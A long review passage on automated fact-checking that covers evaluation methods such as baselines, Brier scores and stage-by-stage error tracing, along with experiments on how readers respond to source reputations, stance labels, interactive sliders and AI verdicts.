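A system that adds up stances is best suited to the first group, about 27% of the claims. Reputation could help with the 14 claims from sources that were not credible, but only if the system traces each claim to its origin and can treat an outlet's support as evidence against the claim. For the 35 claims based on bad reasoning, the system would have to find out why somebody believed the claim, which neither stance nor reputation reveals.

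Lu and Setiawan's results show how far this applies to AVeriTeC. The table splits the model's accuracy by whether they could find any evidence dated before the claim:

| Evidence from before the claim | Claims | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |

More than half the claims had no evidence that was demonstrably older than the claim. That figure overstates the problem, because many pages had no usable date. Lu and Setiawan's cutoff is also stricter than that of Glockner and colleagues, who allow any evidence published before the fact-check. For claims with earlier evidence, later evidence added only 3.1 points, and part of that gain may come from undated older pages.

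Nearly every claim in QuanTemp++ had evidence that predated it, probably because official statistics often exist before someone misquotes them. The argument is therefore strongest for invented stories and weakest for claims that existing records can settle. Lu and Setiawan do not establish how often good evidence exists before a claim appears.

### Score the probabilities

Accuracy considers only the verdict to which a system gives the highest probability. The *Brier score* takes every probability into account:

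Brier score for one claim = sum over all possible verdicts of (probability of the verdict − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the others. A system's score is the average over all claims, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Nguyen and colleagues used this version for Emergent's three labels.

In the invented IBM example, the system gave "true" 20%, "unknown" 45% and "false" 35%. If the correct label is "unknown", the score is

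(0.20 − 0)² + (0.45 − 1)² + (0.35 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.3025 + 0.1225 = 0.465

Now compare it with a more confident system that gives "unknown" 90% and each of the other verdicts 5%:

| Correct label | Cautious system | Confident system |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.465 | 0.015 |
| False | 0.665 | 1.715 |
| True | 0.965 | 1.715 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the two systems, because both answer "unknown" every time. The Brier score can, because it improves when confidence is justified and worsens sharply when it isn't. If the cautious system's probabilities are correct for claims of this kind, it will average 0.635 on them and the confident one 0.950, where lower is better. The Brier score therefore suits undecided claims, for which readers need to know how uncertain the verdict is.

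The Brier score needs a baseline too. A system that gave every Emergent claim the same probabilities, matching the collection's shares of true, false and unknown claims (21%, 37% and 42%), would score 0.643. Those probabilities would be well calibrated, meaning they match how often each label occurs, but they wouldn't help tell true claims from false ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because the score also reflects how well a system separates different cases. An evaluator should therefore also check whether verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

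Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. El Lahib and colleagues use a version for yes-or-no questions in which always answering 50% scores 0.25, whereas the formula above gives 0.5. Many papers give no Brier score. *R2VC* (2026), which describes another fact-checking system, reports finding none in the papers it cites for comparison.

Abstentions need a similar comparison. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that could answer "uncertain". The system gave verdicts on 89 of 95 claims and got two wrong, an accuracy of 97.8%. A simpler search system using the same model, GPT-5.4, answered all 95 and also got two wrong, so abstaining left six claims without a verdict and did not reduce the number of errors. The test was probably too easy to show a benefit, since GPT-5.4 was right on 96.8% of the claims without any search.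 Every claim was also either true or false, so "uncertain" could never be the correct answer.

### Find the stage that failed

A wrong verdict doesn't show whether the system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for each of their 293 claims from the collection to the final verdict. They separated four steps: retrieving passages, deciding whether to search again, judging the claim, and applying rules that could overturn the model's verdict. The model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

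The first test used small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had selected, which made the search easy. The system still got 78 claims wrong. Sixteen of these came from the datasets based on Wikipedia and had the label "not enough information", so there was no selected evidence to trace. For the other 62, the table shows where the first problem appeared. The last column gives the results of repeating the test with the full collections, which contain millions of passages.

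| First problem | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence present but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but dropped before judgment | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

In 33 of the 56 cases with complete evidence, the system answered "not enough information" even though the evidence settled the claim. The model abstained in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that a rule changed to "not enough information".

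One rule required an extra check when a claim reported what somebody had said. The word "declared" triggered it in a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, and "states" triggered it in a claim about the share of revenue that goes to Nigeria's states. Both times, the rule rejected a correct verdict. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Always answering "refuted" would have got 66 right.

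Better searching could not have fixed these errors. On the small collections, more elaborate search methods made two to nine times as many calls to the model but did not consistently improve results. With the full collections, missing or unretrieved evidence became the most common problem, so the diagnosis depends on the test conditions. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because for AVeriTeC's full collections "complete" means only that the system reached every cited page, perhaps without the relevant passage. Pavlíček and colleagues had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the figures may not hold for new claims.

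Four of the remaining abstentions support Glockner and colleagues' argument. In each, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the model's answer was that this did not settle whether the event had happened.

An evaluator can test a system that combines stance and reputation by replacing one part at a time. If verdicts improve sharply when journalists' stance labels replace the program's, stance detection is the weak point. If shuffling the reputation scores among outlets changes nothing, the scores are not contributing to the verdicts.

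### Results that need their own line

An average score can hide near-total failure on a small group of claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) found that every system in a competition on claims combining text and images scored close to zero on those with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

Overall accuracy can also hide failures on claims that a reputable outlet got wrong. Suppose the highest-rated outlet is right on 90% of claims. A system that copies it will score 90% overall but 0% on the claims the outlet got wrong, and only the second figure shows that the system ignores all other evidence.

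A test set also needs enough claims in its small groups. Pavlíček and colleagues' AVeriTeC sample had only six claims with conflicting evidence, so one claim changes the result for that group by 17 percentage points. With 30 claims and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is still about 16 points either way.

### Checklist

1. Give overall and macro-averaged accuracy next to the result of always choosing the most common verdict.
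2. Run the system twice and treat smaller differences than that as noise.
3. Remove fact-checks, pages that repeat them, and anything published after the date on which the system is supposed to be answering.
4. Run the language model without evidence, and include claims newer than its training data.
5. Give the Brier score, the number of abstentions, and the number of wrong verdicts that the abstentions prevented.
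6. Save the articles, stances, reputations and verdict before and after any final rules, so that each error can be traced to a stage.
7. Give separate results for:
   - partly true claims
   - unproven claims
   - claims covered mainly by outlets the system has never rated
   - claims on which a reputable outlet is wrong

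## What readers do with a system that shows its reasons

A reader who sees only the words "probably false" can only accept or reject the verdict. If the system also shows the outlets, their reputations and the articles' stances, the reader can look for mistakes. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran most of the early experiments on whether people do this and whether it improves their judgment, using versions of one interface.

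### The interface

The fact-checking website that Nguyen and colleagues built for *Believe it or not* shows the claim and the verdict at the top of the page, such as 80% confidence that the claim is true. A table below lists each article's outlet, a slider for the outlet's reputation (low, unknown or high), the headline, and a slider for the article's stance (deny, neutral or support). The headline links to the article, and the outlet's name links to a list of its articles in the training data, with the journalists' verdict on each claim. A reader can therefore see, for example, that an outlet has a low reputation because it supported several false claims.

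Moving a slider changes the verdict immediately. If a reader moves a reputable outlet's article from "support" to "deny", the claim's chance of being true usually falls. Readers can use the sliders to see how much each article affects the verdict, to correct a stance that the program misread, or to enter their own opinion of an outlet. Anyone can check a stance by opening the article, but a reader who lowers an outlet's reputation may have no evidence for doing so.

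### Readers follow the labels

In the first of their three experiments, Nguyen and colleagues asked 113 paid online workers to judge five claims from Emergent, on which the stance classifier's error rate ranged from 0% to 90%. Everyone saw a screenshot of the results page without the verdict. For 58 people it showed only outlets and headlines, and for the other 55 it also showed the system's source reputations and stance labels. The workers rated each claim on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and their error was the number of steps between their rating and the correct end of the scale. They then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

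People's errors roughly followed the classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect of each label with a regression that allowed for harder claims and better judges. A positive number means larger human errors:

| Effect of each label | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stance | −0.053 (p = 0.064) | −0.016 (p = 0.523) |
| Wrong stance | +0.076 (p = 0.014) | +0.063 (p = 0.040) |

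In the standard version of this regression, the effects add up on a logarithmic scale. The claim that Tiger Woods was serving a drug suspension had eight wrong labels and two correct ones, so the total effect is 8 × 0.076 − 2 × 0.053, or about 0.50, which multiplies the odds of a worse answer by about 1.65. Ten correct labels would multiply them by 0.59, and seven correct with three wrong, the classifier's average, by 0.87. On these estimates, the labels would help a little if the errors were spread evenly over all claims, but they do harm because the errors are concentrated in a few.

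A wrong label appears to hurt more than a correct one helps (0.076 versus 0.053), but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so it could easily be chance. The estimates also rest on only five claims. The people who saw stance labels also saw reputations, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The workers who hadn't seen the labels changed their answers more when the system's verdict appeared. The verdict helped them on the true claim about a boy invoiced for missing a birthday party, but misled them on the exaggerated claim about a police officer's suicide. Workers were paid per task, so some may have copied the system to finish sooner, but Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of this in the answers.

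### Whether sliders help

The second experiment tested whether readers could correct the system's mistakes. Of 109 new participants, 58 could move the sliders and 51 saw the same page with fixed values. In a game, they judged each claim true or false and stated their confidence. A correct answer at 75% confidence won 15 points out of a possible 20, and a wrong one lost 15. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right.

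People with sliders scored 1.7 points more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166, 95% confidence interval about −0.7 to +4.1 points). If the true gain were 1.7 points, an experiment with twice as many people would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

The average also combines claims with different results. On the three claims where the system did badly, people with sliders scored higher on average than people without them. On the two it got right, the typical score was about the same in both groups, but the weaker players did worse with sliders than without. This makes sense, since changing a correct verdict can only make it worse, but the pattern comes from only five claims.

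It is also unclear whether moving the sliders was what helped. Of the people who had sliders, 79% used them on the Woods claim, 59% on the claim about Ebola in Kansas City, and about 45% on the rest. People who moved them scored no differently from those who left them alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trying the sliders on the first claim taught people to doubt the system on the second. That is possible, but the group without sliders also learned the right answer after each claim, so it had reason to doubt the system too.

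The scoring makes the points harder to interpret because, unlike the Brier score, it rewards players for overstating their confidence. A player who is 60% sure of an answer gains 2.4 points on average by reporting 60% confidence, but 4 points by reporting 100%. The best strategy is to claim complete certainty whenever one answer seems even slightly more likely.

In the third experiment, 106 people did the task either as a game or without the points. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in scores or in how many extra claims people chose to check.

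The paper's abstract claims more than these results support. It says that people who could interact with incorrect predictions "were often able" to improve their performance, but doesn't mention that the overall difference was not significant. The discussion does mention this and advises caution. The abstract also calls transparent models key to working with fallible AI, but the experiments did not compare a transparent system with an opaque one, since everyone saw at least the outlets and headlines.

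In the group's other 2018 paper, on the joint model, Nguyen and colleagues had 23 graduate students, mostly in computer and information science, try a web tool on claims of their choice. Some students saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a chart of the outlets' reputations and stances. Those who saw the chart were more satisfied (p = 0.058) and found the tool more trustworthy (p = 0.138), but neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level. The dissatisfied students had mostly entered claims they thought they knew the answer to and received a different verdict. The chart helped them understand why, but the study did not measure whether it helped anyone judge a claim correctly. Greater trust in a system that is often wrong could make people's judgments worse.

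### Where readers look

Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, used an eye tracker to record where on the page people looked. Forty participants checked 24 claims about COVID-19, half of them with sliders and half with fixed values. Eight claims were true, eight false, and eight "unsure", meaning partly true or not fully proven. The researchers picked five articles for each claim and labelled the stances by hand, so participants probably saw few of the wrong stance labels that had misled people in 2018.

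Headlines drew the most attention, followed by source reputation, the outlet's name and the article's stance. The verdict drew little, and the claim itself drew least. Each page had five each of headlines, reputations, names and stances, but only one verdict and one claim. A headline also takes longer to read than a slider setting. The differences in attention therefore don't show that readers care more about the reasons than about the verdict, which someone could glance at once and adopt. To find out how much weight readers give to each element, researchers have to vary one at a time.

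Participants spent more time reading the articles than using the interface, and they read for longer when they had sliders. This is encouraging, but they were in a laboratory with no time limit, and people checking a rumour on their phones may open fewer articles.

People looked at "unsure" claims more often, and for longer in total, than at true or false claims. Sliders increased attention to all three kinds by amounts that didn't differ significantly. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because people have to look at a slider to move it. They didn't report a significantly higher mental workload with sliders, although a study of 40 people could miss a modest difference.

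Readers who look longer at an "unsure" claim may be checking it carefully, or they may be confused. The 2022 paper can't distinguish these because it doesn't analyse what participants believed. The "unsure" group also mixes partly true claims, where a reader has to find the false part, with unproven claims, where a reader has to notice that good evidence is missing.

### Effort and changes of mind

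Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *True or false?*, did analyse beliefs, apparently using data from the same sessions, since the numbers of participants, women and claims all match. They left out the "unsure" claims to study the clearer cases first. They also measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort:

relative dilation = (current pupil diameter − the person's average diameter) ÷ the person's average diameter

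Shi and colleagues report that incorrect evidence took more effort to read when the claim was true, while correct evidence took more effort when it was false. More simply, headlines that denied the claim took more effort in both cases. This matters for false claims because the denials are what the reader most needs to understand. Effort also fell steadily from the first headline to the fifth, so a denial at the bottom of the list may get less thought.

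Participants kept a correct belief in 44.22% of trials and corrected their belief in 46.56%. Shi and colleagues conclude from this total of more than 90% that the system helped people recognise misinformation. But no group judged the same claims without the system, and people who read the same five articles in a plain list might have done as well. The definition of "corrected" is also generous, because it includes any move towards the truth. A person who went from "false" to "neutral" on a true claim counts as corrected, despite still not believing it.

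### Explanations compared with a bare verdict

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues made the missing comparison on a larger scale in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020). Participants chose 12 stories to share from a feed in which half the stories were false. Each story came with a list of related articles. Depending on their group, participants saw no AI verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict with explanations. Some explanations showed how much the outlet, the article's text and the headline each contributed to the verdict.

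Without AI, 68.4% of the stories people shared were true. When people saw the AI's verdict and all its explanations, 75.05% were. That was not significantly higher than with the verdict alone, so most of the benefit may have come from the verdict.

One kind of explanation did change people's behaviour. People who saw only highlighted keywords agreed with the AI on 51% of stories, compared with about 70% in the other AI groups. Mohseni and colleagues consider this a reasonable loss of trust in a crude method. But they had arranged the feed so that the AI was right 75% of the time, so people who agreed with it only half the time were probably rejecting many correct verdicts. An explanation that makes readers more sceptical is useful only if it helps them tell the AI's wrong verdicts from its correct ones.

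In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people what they relied on when deciding whether to accept an AI's verdict. Each person assessed eight claims and could open two documents for each. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8% and its verdict in 41.1%. Eye tracking gave similar results, though people don't always know what influenced them. Participants accepted 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Written explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted a verdict.

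These figures depend partly on how Warren and colleagues framed the task. In a pilot, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and added a five-minute limit. Ordinary readers who want to know whether a claim is true may behave more like the people in the pilot.

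Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names so that participants' opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. Many participants complained, and some tried to work out the source from the format, the language or the use of statistics. One reported siding with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although nothing on the page identified a source. Readers therefore still judge an outlet's reputation when its name is hidden, but from weaker clues.

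### Showing evidence without a judgment

If readers follow wrong labels, a designer could show them the evidence and leave out the labels. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with people checking sentences written by Gemini. It focused on 280 sentences about which the study's AI checker had low confidence. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and quoted passages.

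The passages raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, even though people weren't shown its judgment. On sentences it had misjudged, the passages made no significant difference (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and judgments, their accuracy reached 86% on the sentences it got right, but on those it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help.

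In a later round, the participants had more practice and did better on their own. The passages no longer helped them, and the full display of reasoning, judgments and confidence lowered their accuracy. An interface that helps beginners may therefore be a poor choice for regular users, and a study with a single short session can't test for this.

A stance label is a smaller judgment of the same kind, so the results suggest showing readers the sentence in which an article supports or denies the claim before showing the label. Readers could then form their own view first. This wouldn't remove every problem, because the system would still choose which articles and sentences they see.

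Withholding the verdict can also make people less accurate. In *Keep talking and nobody decides* (2024), Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues had 99 people judge social media posts with two versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. One opened by saying whether the post contained misinformation, and the other only offered to discuss it. People were right 82% of the time with the first and 76% with the second, although they exchanged more messages with the second. The paper doesn't report how accurate the chatbot's opening verdicts were, and if they were nearly always right, the test favoured the version that gave them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat longer use of a system, or more attention to it, as a sign of better judgment.

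Newer tools have kept parts of the 2018 display. *Veracity* (2025) describes one in which a language model scores the reliability of each claim from 0% to 100% and recommends sharing it only if the score is above 60%. The page lists the sources and their average credibility, but the average doesn't show which side the more credible sources are on. If two outlets rated 0.9 deny a claim and two rated 0.3 support it, the average is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if they swap sides. Readers can see the difference in the 2018 interface's table of outlets and stances.

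*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) is a study of 22 people using an AI tool to check articles based on data. Thirteen let the AI make the first assessment and kept the final decision. One stopped using its automatic check after a single wrong verdict. The researchers compared 79 of the tool's verdicts with their own. Only one was "unverifiable", and it was not for the claim they had defined as unverifiable. Someone who lets such a tool assess an unproven claim first will probably start from a verdict that is too definite.

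### Building the verdict one wants

Readers can use sliders to correct a wrong verdict or to overturn a correct one. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "self-constructed echo chambers", in which people adjust the system until it agrees with them. They also worry that groups with competing interests could share such "corrections" to manipulate fact-checking tools.

Das, Mehta and Lease (2019), in *CobWeb*, tried to make this bias visible. Their version of the interface adds a slider for the reader's political leaning, from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). When the reader changes an outlet's reputation, the system updates its estimate of the reader's leaning:

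change in the reader's leaning = change in the outlet's reputation × the outlet's leaning

When the reader moves the political leaning slider, each outlet's reputation changes by the distance moved multiplied by the outlet's own leaning. Suppose a conservative outlet (+1) supports a claim, a liberal outlet (−1) denies it, and both have a reputation of 0.5. In the simple sum, the claim's score is zero. Moving the slider 0.4 towards conservative changes the reputations to 0.9 and 0.1, and the score to +0.8. Moving it 0.4 towards liberal changes the score to −0.8. The articles are the same each time, so the reader can see that the verdict depends on which political side's outlets are trusted more.

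Das and colleagues tested the interface on ten people, mostly graduate students, using fictional outlets. Eight found the leaning slider useful for judging claims, but many didn't fully understand it. In one task, an outlet had a political leaning and a middling reputation. Only three people correctly predicted where the system would place the reader, and six expected "neutral". Das and colleagues think these six confused the outlet's reputation with its bias.

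If a reader lowers a conservative outlet's reputation because it printed a false story, the system's slider moves towards "liberal", just as it would if the reader disliked the outlet's politics. A reader with good reasons for distrusting an outlet would therefore look biased.

None of these experiments shows how often people use sliders to get the verdict they want. The 2018 experiments used claims about subjects such as a golfer's suspension and a birthday party, on which few participants would have had strong loyalties. The game also rewarded participants for being right. Some slider users scored lower on true claims, perhaps because they were confused. A better test would use divisive claims and real outlets, and record whether people lower an outlet's reputation more often when it contradicts them.

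*Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which an AI learned from users' past judgments of tweets and predicted how they would judge new ones. Seeing the predictions influenced users' judgments, and the influence seemed to grow over time, but it was weaker when users had to give reasons. A fact-checker that remembered a reader's reputation settings could have a similar effect, because it would present the reader's earlier opinions as part of a new verdict.

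Language-model fact-checkers offer a more powerful way to intervene than a slider. In *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a professional reads the model's written reasoning and comments on it in ordinary language. An editing program then deletes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the edited text to a new verdict. In a normal conversation, the faulty steps would remain in the text the model works from and could keep influencing it.

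On 172 Snopes claims that were neither fully true nor fully false, this raised the F1 score for the verdict from 0.23 to 0.32. However, the professional in that test was played by another language model with access to the published fact-check, so the improvement shows that the system can use corrections from someone who already knows the answer. Sahnan and colleagues also had people try the system, and these users preferred it to a conversation with the model. But a mistaken or biased professional could presumably steer the model just as easily.

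A designer can make self-confirmation harder without removing the controls. The page could keep the original verdict next to the reader's version, and ask for a reason whenever the reader changes a reputation. It could also apply the new reputation to every claim the reader has checked, so that distrusting an outlet on one claim affects the others. There is evidence that giving reasons helps, but these suggestions are otherwise untested.

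The page could also show what a reader would have to believe for the verdict to change. For the rumour about Robert Plant's contract, it could show that the verdict is "false" unless the reader trusts the Mirror, which supported the rumour, at least as much as US News, which denied it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that two people who disagree about a claim could use the sliders together, each entering the other's opinions, to find which outlet or article they disagree about.

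## How readers weigh the outlet against the content and the verdict

Eye tracking cannot measure how much a signal, such as the logo or the verdict, changes what readers believe, so researchers show different people the same story and vary only that signal.

### Outlet names and logos

In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested the simplest signal, the outlet's name. They showed 562 Americans 24 political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true. One group saw no outlet, one saw the outlet's web address in small grey text, and one saw a banner with the outlet's logo. The groups did not differ significantly in how much more they believed true headlines than false ones. A repeat with 1,845 people also found no benefit from the banner.

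The likely reason is that readers had already learned much the same thing from the headline. In two further surveys, some people rated their trust in 60 news sites, while others rated the plausibility of 600 headlines from those sites without seeing the source. Trust in a site and the plausibility of its headlines correlated at 0.53 in one survey and 0.43 in the other. An outlet's name should therefore matter mainly when a headline's plausibility doesn't match readers' trust in the outlet, and an experiment with 2,007 people confirmed this. Naming the outlet lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised belief in implausible ones from mainstream sites.

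Lower belief in those plausible headlines was not always an improvement. Dias and colleagues checked 120 of them, all from fake-news or highly partisan sites, and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. They could not settle the other 21. A reader who rejected them all because of the source would have rejected more true headlines than false or partly false ones. These were among each site's most successful headlines, so its other articles may be less accurate. Even so, a reader who judges a headline by its plausibility and then gives full weight to the outlet is partly counting the same evidence twice.

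### Ratings next to the news

A logo helps only readers who already know the outlet, but a rating can also inform those who don't. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested ratings in everyday use by offering a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension marks reliable sites with a green shield and unreliable ones with a red shield in search results and social media feeds. Nearly everyone in the group installed it, and 80% still had it running in the last week of the test.

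After about three weeks, the extension had not reduced belief in popular false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, or improved the average quality of the news sites people visited. The final survey included 3,337 people, enough for Aslett and colleagues to rule out even very small average effects on belief.

Most participants had little need for the warnings. Of the 968 whose browsing the researchers recorded, more than 65% had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the test. People may also have heard the false stories on television or from friends, where the extension could not warn them. The experiment therefore shows that installing the extension does little for the average person, but it does not measure how much a red shield affects someone who is reading a false article.

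The tenth of participants with the least reliable news sources seemed to benefit. The average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% while the extension was active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it stopped. But Aslett and colleagues had not planned this comparison and made it for every tenth of the sample, so one positive result could be due to chance.

Ratings look more useful when people see them next to the headline they are judging. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, 2023), ratings made people more selective about which headlines they would share. Fact-checkers' ratings worked better than those of ordinary people, but both helped. People also became more selective about headlines from unrated outlets, probably because the ratings reminded them to think about the source. However, people can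 decline to share a story they believe, so these results don't show that the ratings changed beliefs.

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* did measure belief, using news stories as they came out. Information about the source helped people tell true stories from false ones, and so did access to the full article. Encouraging people to search online raised their belief in true and false stories alike. These results may differ from those on logos because of the age of the stories. Readers may find it harder to judge whether a headline is plausible when it reports something new, and so learn more from the outlet. Source reputation would then be most useful for claims that fact-checkers haven't reached yet, although no experiment here directly compares old and new stories.

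### Verdicts that are wrong or unsure

The influence of a verdict is easiest to see when the verdict is wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw an assessment by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. One half of the sample said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it. The main measure was

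discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

ChatGPT's assessments did not improve discernment. Among people who had to see them, it was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the group without them, a difference that was not significant. The effect on belief depended on ChatGPT's verdict:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief, in percentage points |
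|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

The increase in belief after an "unsure" verdict comes from only two headlines, so something peculiar to those stories could explain it. Alternatively, readers may have taken "unsure" as mild support because ChatGPT called more than half of the headlines false. That would have been a sensible reading in this set, since 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true.

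ChatGPT's verdicts were more useful than the participants' answers suggest. Someone who rejected every headline it called false and believed the rest, including those it was unsure about, would have been right about 34 of the 40. They would have believed 16 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones, a discernment of 70 points. But a reader would have to know how the system tends to err to use "unsure" this way, and the page did not include that information.

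The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. The human verdicts were always right, while ChatGPT's were right for only 21 headlines, so this doesn't show that readers prefer human checkers. Each human fact-check also described the publisher as trustworthy if the headline was true and unreliable if it was false, then gave supporting details. Because the verdict, the source's reputation and the evidence all agreed, the experiment can't show which of them changed readers' minds. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the responses to the human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the rest.

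Current systems that search the web would make fewer of these mistakes, at least on headlines that others have already checked. In the closest later experiment, *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines. The headlines appeared with ChatGPT's assessment of their credibility, a label from the company Ground News showing the outlet's political leaning, the same label reversed, or neither. ChatGPT's assessments had more influence than the outlet labels or the numbers of likes and shares.

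This suggests that readers still give an AI verdict considerable weight. It doesn't show that a verdict outweighs source reputation, because a label such as "left" or "right" describes an outlet's politics, not its accuracy. It also doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment, which separated the effects of correct, wrong and unsure verdicts.

### Prior beliefs and the checker's accuracy

Ignoring a verdict can be reasonable. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people across two studies a false statement about gun control, followed by an automated correction. In the second study, they described the checker as either 67% or 97% accurate. People told 67% continued to believe the statement more if it fitted their earlier views, but those views mattered less among people told 97%.

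Amaddio and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of bias, but an unbiased reader would show the same pattern. Under the log-odds rule, a verdict of "false" from a checker that is right 67% of the time divides the odds that the claim is true by about 2. A verdict from one that is right 97% of the time divides them by about 32. Two readers who start with different beliefs should therefore end up here:

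| Belief before the verdict | After "false" from the 67% checker | After "false" from the 97% checker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 11% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

The two readers end up 55 percentage points apart with the weaker checker and only 10 with the stronger one. Holding on to earlier beliefs after a weak correction doesn't prove that those beliefs were biased, though they may well have been. Telling readers how often a system is right could therefore help them give its verdicts the right weight, provided the figure comes from claims like the one they are reading about.

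### Political differences

Politics may also affect which signal people follow. In April 2026, the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* described two online experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal, one based on news from 2020 and the other on news from 2022. The 370 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw true and false posts about topics such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI system, a person or nobody had checked the post, and whether the post appeared to come from a source with a high or low reputation.

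AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and tended to rely more on the source's reputation. Correcting a false post was also more complicated when it came from a trusted source, particularly if the checker was human.

The announcement gives no effect sizes, and the sample is small for these comparisons. If participants were split evenly by country and politics, each of the four groups had only about 90 people, with several conditions to compare. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust people because they are familiar and predictable, while progressives trust technology. That explanation fits the progressives' answers better than the conservatives', because conservatives did not respond more to human fact-checks than to AI ones.

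Larger experiments that did not focus on this political divide give a mixed picture of what happens when readers know that AI is involved:

- Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when the page said that AI had helped to produce or find them.
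- *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), with 2,049 people, found warnings from AI modestly more effective than warnings from fact-checkers, the platform or other users. The result depended on how much people already trusted the news media.
- Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, found that labelling a story as recommended by AI lowered belief in true news and made no material difference to fake news.

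The last result conflicts with the others less than it seems, because it concerns a recommendation label rather than a fact-check. Readers know that platforms recommend stories to get clicks, so they may reasonably not treat the label as evidence that a story is true. The other two results are fairly good evidence that a fact-check doesn't lose its effect merely because AI had a part in it.

It is less clear whether an AI label narrows or widens the political gap. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment in which Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a false post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction. Readers' political bias in judging the correction was smaller when it came from AI or a crowd of users than when it came from human experts. That is hard to reconcile with an advantage for AI mainly among progressives, but this experiment measured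 the credibility of the correction, while the other measured belief in the news.

### Which sources the verdict cites

An AI verdict can also gain credibility from the sources it cites. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans a false partisan story and then an AI verdict that cited a source from the reader's own political side, the other side, or a third party. Citing a source from the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story favored that side, but it did not help in every case.

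This is partly a sensible way to weigh evidence. A conservative outlet has little political reason to deny a story that conservatives would like to be true, so its denial is more informative than one from a liberal outlet. But a system that used this finding would have to guess each reader's politics, and a well-chosen source would presumably make a wrong verdict more convincing too.

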